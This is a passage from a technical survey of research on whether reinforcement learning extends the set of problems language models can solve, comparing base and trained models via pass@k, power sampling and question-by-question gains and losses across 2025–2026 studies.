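For the Qwen model on MATH-500, sampling at low temperature alone gives about two-thirds of GRPO's improvement, and power sampling gives most of the rest. Power sampling has a higher pass@k than GRPO for every k greater than one. Its large lead over GRPO on Phi is less informative, because GRPO barely improved that model's mathematics and made its programming worse.

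These results are good evidence that on problems of moderate difficulty, much of what reinforcement learning adds to pass@1 was already common in the base model. They are weaker evidence about the power distribution itself. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) shows that the samplers don't reach the power distribution with realistic amounts of computation, and in practice mostly search for responses with high probability under the base model.

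A much simpler search does about as well. Talwar and colleagues generated 16 responses in parallel and, after every 64 tokens, continued only from copies of the four most probable. This scored 70.0% on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 70.6% for Power-SMC, a later power sampler.

They also trained models to match the power distribution more closely. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 73.1% to 78.4% on MATH-500. Phi-3.5-mini-instruct reached 43.6%, less than the 46.6% it scored with Power-SMC. The base Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into very short responses. Every extra token lowers the probability of a response, so sharpening whole responses favours short ones, even when they contain too little reasoning to solve the problem.

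Sharpening can also extend a model's effective support. Sharpening Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with α = 1.5 raised its pass@k at large k, although stronger sharpening lowered it. Mild sharpening must therefore have made some rare correct responses more likely, even though training used no information about which responses were correct.

*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) compares sharpening with reinforcement learning on correct answers more directly, using the same training procedure for both. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, ordinary sampling scored 58.3%, power sampling 65.8% and reinforcement learning on correct answers 66.9%. When the model was trained to favour its own most likely responses, its accuracy reached 63.5% at the best checkpoint, then fell to 19.6% as training continued.

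On the harder AIME and HMMT problems, power sampling with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 scored below ordinary sampling, whereas rewarding correct answers raised both pass@1 and pass@k. Part of the shortfall may come from the sampler. At α = 1, the power distribution is the same as the base model's, so power sampling should not change the score, but in the MATH-500 tests with the smaller Qwen model the score dropped from 58.3% to 47.7%.

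Sharpening also fails on hard problems for a more basic reason, which is that it favors the most likely response even when that response is wrong. If a model gives one correct response a probability of 0.25 and one wrong response 0.75, sharpening with α = 4 lowers the probability of the correct response to 0.012, whereas training with a reward for correct answers raises it.

Reinforcement learning can therefore do more than sharpen a model, but this doesn't show that it can produce responses the base model couldn't. The ideal KL-penalized policy also only reweights the base model's responses, yet in the running example it could raise the total probability of correct responses to almost 1, while sharpening would probably lower it.

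## Measurements of support before and after training

Researchers test whether training has extended a model's effective support by comparing which questions the base and trained models solve within hundreds or thousands of samples. Studies since 2025 have reached conflicting results, partly because they start from different models and use tasks of very different difficulty.

### Crossing pass@k curves

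The debate began in April 2025 with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, by Yue, Chen and colleagues. They compared the 7B, 14B and 32B Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B to versions of the same models trained with GRPO on mathematics problems. They sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, with up to 16,384 tokens per response.

The trained models scored higher with one attempt per question, but the base models overtook them on all six mathematics benchmarks when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9% with 128 attempts per question. The base models also overtook the trained models on programming problems, where a lucky guess is unlikely to pass every test, and on mathematics problems with images.

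In Yue and colleagues' own training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Sampling 32 rollouts per prompt instead of eight raised pass@k slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one. A KL penalty with β = 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. Plyusov and colleagues found the opposite with the same coefficient, so the effect of a weak penalty seems to depend on the rest of the training setup.

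Sharper sampling explained only part of the losses. Raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's improved its pass@k slightly, but left it below the base model's.

Yue and colleagues went further and argued that the base model already contains the trained model's reasoning. For two AIME 2024 problems, they measured the perplexity of 16 responses from the trained model under the base model. The values matched the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses. However, a response can have low perplexity even if it depends on a single step that the base model would rarely take. The token rankings in the previous section have the same limitation.

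Correct answers reached through wrong reasoning could also make the curves cross. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues report that the DAPO-trained version of Qwen2.5-32B stayed ahead of its base model at every k up to 1,024 when a correct answer counted only if an AI judge also accepted the reasoning. However, the judge's reliability is uncertain for the reasons given earlier.

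Wen and colleagues also prove that checking only final answers can improve reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to a correct answer with probability α and flawed reasoning with a smaller probability β. If a share p of responses reason soundly and σ is the standard deviation of the reward, the average GRPO advantages are

sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

flawed reasoning: −p(α − β)/σ

With p = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the expected advantage is about 1.46 for sound reasoning and −0.36 for unsound reasoning, so training favours sound reasoning. The proof assumes large groups that contain both successes and failures, so it doesn't cover questions that the base model never solves.

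### Questions gained and lost

Average pass@k can stay constant during training even if the model starts solving some questions and stops solving others. In the October 2026 version of their paper, Wu and colleagues therefore compare the base and trained models question by question. A question is preserved if both models solve it at least once, gained if only the trained model does, lost if only the base model does, and never solved if neither does.

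| Trained model | Preserved | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |
| OVR-7B (images) | 781 | 3 | 4 | 516 |

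Every model answered mathematics questions, and the first six also answered questions on science, programming, logic, language and factual knowledge. Most models generated 8,192 samples per mathematics question and 2,048 per question in other subjects. The 14-billion-parameter models generated half as many, and OLMo generated 256.

Losses outnumber gains for every model, but chance could explain the imbalance for some of them. If gains and losses were equally likely, an imbalance as large as Phi-4's would occur about a third of the time, and one as large as OLMo's about one time in seven. The ProRL imbalance is far too large for chance to explain.

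The ratio of losses to gains also depends on how many questions the base model solves. The base model for ProRL-1.5B-v2 solved 2,563 questions and failed 841. After training, ProRL-1.5B-v2 failed 175 (6.8%) of the questions the base model had solved and solved 48 (5.7%) of those the base model had failed. The 3.6-to-1 ratio is partly due to how few questions were left to gain.

The base model for AceReason-7B solved every problem in AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, and all but one of the 500 in MATH-500. With at most one unsolved problem left in each, these benchmarks can show almost no expansion of support, however much training has improved the model.

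ProRL, AceReason and Skywork all started from distilled models, which had learned to imitate responses from DeepSeek-R1, a model trained with reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues found that one such distilled model scored well above its original base, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every k they tested. Anything that DeepSeek-R1 learned from reinforcement learning and that distillation passed on therefore counts as part of the base model's support in the ProRL, AceReason and Skywork comparisons. These comparisons show only that a further round of reinforcement learning adds few questions the model can solve, not that reinforcement learning never adds any. The Qwen2.5 comparisons by Yue and colleagues largely avoid this problem because training began from pretrained models.

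### Where ProRL gained and where it lost

The Reasoning Gym puzzles leave more room for improvement than standard mathematics benchmarks. For each task, the table shows the share of questions solved in one attempt and the share solved with the largest number of samples that Wu and colleagues report.

| Task | Base, one attempt | ProRL, one attempt | Largest number of samples | Base, at that number | ProRL, at that number |
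|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 0% | 18% | 8,192 | 100% | 100% |
| Graph colouring, hard | 12% | 96% | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Graph colouring, 20 vertices | 0% | 88.1% | 4,096 | 90.1% | 100% |
| arc_1d | 1.0% | 4.0% | 2,048 | 57.0% | 68.0% |
| boxnet | 2.4% | 9.7% | 16,384 | 34.5% | 49.2% |
| Leg counting | 4% | 28% | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |
| Family relationships | 14% | 84% | 1,024 | 100% | 88% |
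| Power function | 46.5% | 62.4% | 1,024 | 100% | 90.1% |

On the dice puzzles, ProRL solved every question within 32 samples, while the base model needed 8,192. Training can thus greatly reduce the number of samples needed without increasing the total number of questions solved.

Wu and colleagues count three tasks as real expansion: graph colouring with 20 vertices; arc_1d, where the model must find the rule that changes one row of digits into another; and boxnet, a planning puzzle. The graph-colouring gap would probably close with more samples, because the base model's score was still rising quickly, from 41% at 1,024 samples to 76% at 2,048 and 90% at 4,096. Boxnet is the best case for expansion, because ProRL's lead grew from about 11 points at 128 samples to about 15 at 16,384.

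They suggest that the base model may be able to do each part of these tasks but seldom gets every part right in one response, or that it may fail to write its answer in the required format. They had already made the prompts clearer and the answer extraction more lenient, so formatting can explain only the failures that these changes didn't fix.

On leg counting, which asks for the total number of legs in a list of animals, ProRL solved 30% of questions with two samples per question and still 30% with 1,024. The base model's score kept rising with more samples and passed ProRL's at 256. Some of that rise could come from lucky guesses, which are even easier on the family relationships task, where the answer is a single word such as "aunt".

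### Changes over 300 training steps

To see when losses occur, Wu and colleagues trained the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model with DAPO and tested it every 30 steps, with 256 samples per question.

| Benchmark | Start | Step 150 | Step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 83.3% | 80.0% | 73.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 70.0% | 73.3% | 66.7% |
| Minerva | 62.5% | 62.5% | 58.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 88.0% | 85.5% | 79.7% |

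The clearest results are on OlympiadBench, which has 675 questions. At step 30 the model had gained 13 questions and lost 22. By step 300 it had gained five and lost 61, so some early gains had disappeared. The small rise on AIME 2025 comes from a single problem.

Yao and colleagues predicted that training would first narrow a model's abilities and later extend them. This run shows no such recovery, although 300 steps may be too few to reach the later stage.

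Entropy per token would not have revealed the losses reliably. In ProRL, average entropy per token rose from 0.44 to 0.52 nats while the entropy of the final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66, so the model was writing more varied text but arriving at fewer different answers.

### A comparison with supervised training

Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset, DeepMath-103K, in two ways: with DAPO and with supervised fine-tuning. The table shows pass@256.

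| Benchmark | Base | Supervised | DAPO | Gained and lost, supervised | Gained and lost, DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 50.0% | 63.3% | 56.7% | 5 and 1 | 2 and 0 |
| AMC 2023 | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 0 and 0 | 0 and 3 |
| MATH-500 | 96.4% | 99.0% | 95.2% | 15 and 2 | 6 and 12 |
| Minerva | 63.2% | 66.9% | 55.1% | 28 and 18 | 12 and 34 |
| OlympiadBench | 78.2% | 81.8% | 72.9% | 49 and 25 | 25 and 61 |

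The exception was AIME 2024, where DAPO scored 66.7% and the other two models scored 63.3%, a difference of one problem. With a single attempt, DAPO scored higher than supervised training on MATH-500 (85.0% against 78.2%) and Minerva (40.8% against 36.0%).

This is good evidence that the losses don't come from the problems or the starting model, since both were the same. But the comparison favors supervised training, because the worked solutions in DeepMath-103K come from DeepSeek-R1. The supervised model could copy a stronger model, while the DAPO model had only its own attempts and a verifier.

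### Learning tasks that the base model never solved

Researchers usually cite NVIDIA's own evaluation of ProRL as evidence that training can expand a model's support. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that NVIDIA found prolonged training extends a model's abilities on tasks where the base model does poorly, specifically puzzles in which letters form two-dimensional patterns. According to Wen and colleagues, NVIDIA also acknowledged a loss in pass@k. Four of ProRL's authors also co-wrote *The Invisible Leash*, so the two papers don't come from opposing camps.

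Sun and colleagues designed a cleaner test called DELTA, a benchmark of generated programming problems. One part is based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which a factory sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. The model has to write the factory as a program in a language the researchers invented and describe in the prompt. In the family of problems they studied most, the program must accept exactly the tapes that contain a given colour sequence.

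Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 solved none of the 100 test problems with 128 samples each. All 12,800 samples failed, so its average success probability per sample was probably below 0.023%. GRPO with a reward only for fully correct programs made no progress, as expected when nearly every group contains only failures.

Learning started when programs were rewarded for the share of test cases they passed. On its own, this reward stopped helping after about 100 steps, when hardly any program passed every test. Training then switched to the strict reward. Fewer than 1% of rollouts succeeded for about 450 more steps, then the success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%. The trained model solved the whole test set.

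The number of rollouts makes the long plateau less puzzling. Each step used 48 prompts with 16 rollouts each, or 768 rollouts in total, so even a 0.1% success rate would have given the optimizer about 350 correct programs over those 450 steps.

Another way to start learning was to train first on simpler families and then on one about matching patterns, which also led to near-complete success. Replacing the pattern-matching family with one of similar difficulty about comparing numbers did not. Partial credit failed on a harder family, where the share of tests passed rose a little but no program passed them all.

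DELTA is the strongest evidence here that reinforcement learning can extend effective support, because the model learned from its own attempts, without worked solutions. It had solved none of the problems in 128 attempts, and it learned to solve all of them. The result is consistent with the earlier argument about all-fail groups, since partial credit supplied information that a 0-or-1 verifier had not provided.

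The new skills transferred unevenly. On a second set of tasks, programs that simulate bouncing balls, after training on six separate skills, the model solved 60–70% of problems that combined two of them, up from almost none. It still solved almost none of the problems that needed a qualitatively different idea, such as spotting that a ball's path repeats exactly.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained models in three rounds. In each round, they found problems that the model rarely or never solved in 256 samples, trained it on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and then ran GRPO. Average pass@256 over five models rose by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary GRPO lowered it by 0.5. Of 538 cases in which a base model had never solved a test question, the trained model solved 226. However, 350 cases were unsolved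 after training, which implies that the trained models failed on 38 that the base models had solved.

These figures should be read with caution. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Cai and colleagues list 86 unsolved questions, but their published benchmark scores imply 53. Some base scores are also surprisingly low. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved only 15% of MATH-500 in one attempt, which suggests that a length limit or answer format lowered its score. If so, part of the improvement may come from the model learning to finish its answers.

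### Later and larger runs

*AuXSpec* (2026), which trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications of what programs should do, reports one of the most lopsided results in favour of expansion. Within 256 samples, the model solved 33 of about 300 problems only after reinforcement learning and one only before it. It reached 85.7% with 256 samples before reinforcement learning and 88.2% with just eight afterwards. However, the gap at equal sample counts was narrowing, from 13.0 points at 128 samples to 10.6 at 256, and the model had already had supervised training on the task before reinforcement learning.

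Tasks with several rounds of interaction may also favour expansion. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) trained models to act in games and to revise programs over several turns. Across three algorithms and several models, the trained agents stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew. An agent sees the results of its earlier actions, so a small improvement at each turn can compound over a long task, as it does over the tokens of a long response.

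Other recent tests found no expansion, but some were too easy or too small to detect one. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school arithmetic problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before training, when it always chose the most probable token, but got right afterward. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples and had a 23.5% chance of solving one in a single sample, so these problems were not near the limit of its support. *What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes that training Qwen3-14B found essentially no new problems, because pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. If the test had 30 problems, as those scores suggest, the difference is one problem.

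The prompt and length limit can account for much of an apparent expansion in support. Some models can answer either directly or in a thinking mode that produces long reasoning first. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) compared a trained model with its starting checkpoint on difficult mathematics problems, using up to 256 samples. Running the checkpoint in thinking mode with a 16,000-token limit brought its scores at large k close to the trained model's. Training still improved pass@1 by 7.2 points when both models used the same mode and limit, partly because it cut the share of unfinished responses from 9.6% to 1.6%.

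Developers of the largest models rarely publish this kind of comparison. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), for example, reports that reinforcement learning raised the larger of two models from 58.4% to 72.6% on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, and the smaller from 48.7% to 65.7%. These scores are averages over three attempts, so the gains could come from new abilities, greater reliability or both.

### How training on one skill limits later training

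Losing support matters most if a developer wants to train the model further, since the next stage can reinforce only what the model still samples. Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* with two tasks: solving mathematics problems, and following instructions about the form of a response, such as its length or required keywords. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on each task alone, and on one task followed by the other, in both orders.

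Mathematics training made the models better at following instructions on average but lowered the share of prompts they satisfied at least once in 32 attempts. The table shows the changes in percentage points on two instruction-following benchmarks.

| Model | Benchmark | One attempt | Best of 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | IFEval | +6.5 | −9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | IFBench | +3.2 | −6.7 |
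| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | IFEval | +7.9 | −11.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | IFBench | +1.6 | −3.7 |

Prompts that the model satisfied some of the time before training became ones that it satisfied always or never. This is the same pattern that Yue and colleagues found, but on a task that the training never rewarded.

Instruction training steadily reduced the share of AIME problems the model solved in 4 to 32 attempts. The model went from working step by step to answering immediately.

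When mathematics training started from this point, 65.6% of prompts failed in all 32 attempts and 33.6% were mixed, with both successes and failures. After 20 steps, 50.8% still failed every time, 47.7% succeeded every time and only 1.6% were mixed. Training had therefore made the model reliable on many prompts, including some it had never solved before. But it had also left very few mixed prompts, the only ones that give GRPO a gradient, while half of the prompts remained unsolved.

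In the reverse order, with mathematics first, instruction training erased much of the gain in mathematics. A KL penalty (β = 0.12) towards the mathematics-trained model largely prevented this loss, but gave the smallest improvement in following instructions.

Wei and colleagues traced the changes to the first few tokens of a response. They gave the base and trained models the same text and compared their next-token probabilities. On AIME problems, the difference at the first token was 10 to 107 times as large as in the middle of the response. After mathematics training, the most likely first token was one that leads into a derivation, such as "To" or "Alright", while after instruction training it was "Answer".

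At the positions that changed most, the trained model's preferred token was usually among the base model's top three. The first token of the response was an exception after instruction training. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the usual first token after training had a probability of only about 0.4% under the base model.

They tested whether the opening causes the loss by forcing the instruction-trained models to begin with a token or phrase typical of step-by-step work, without changing any weights. Both models then solved more mathematics problems within 32 attempts. Of the base models, Qwen3-8B-Base did worse when forced to open with a direct answer, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B did not. When they inserted the same direct-answer token later in a response, Qwen3-8B-Base returned to step-by-step work.

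Each setting had only one training run, so the exact figures could change with another random seed. The forced openings are still strong evidence that the model could solve at least some of the lost problems after training, but now rarely began its responses in a way that led to the solution.

Wei and colleagues had difficulty preserving the better, step-by-step opening. They first trained a model on 50 correct solutions written in that style and then began instruction training. At step 70, only 3% of its responses to AIME problems opened with a direct answer, but by step 100 all of them did.
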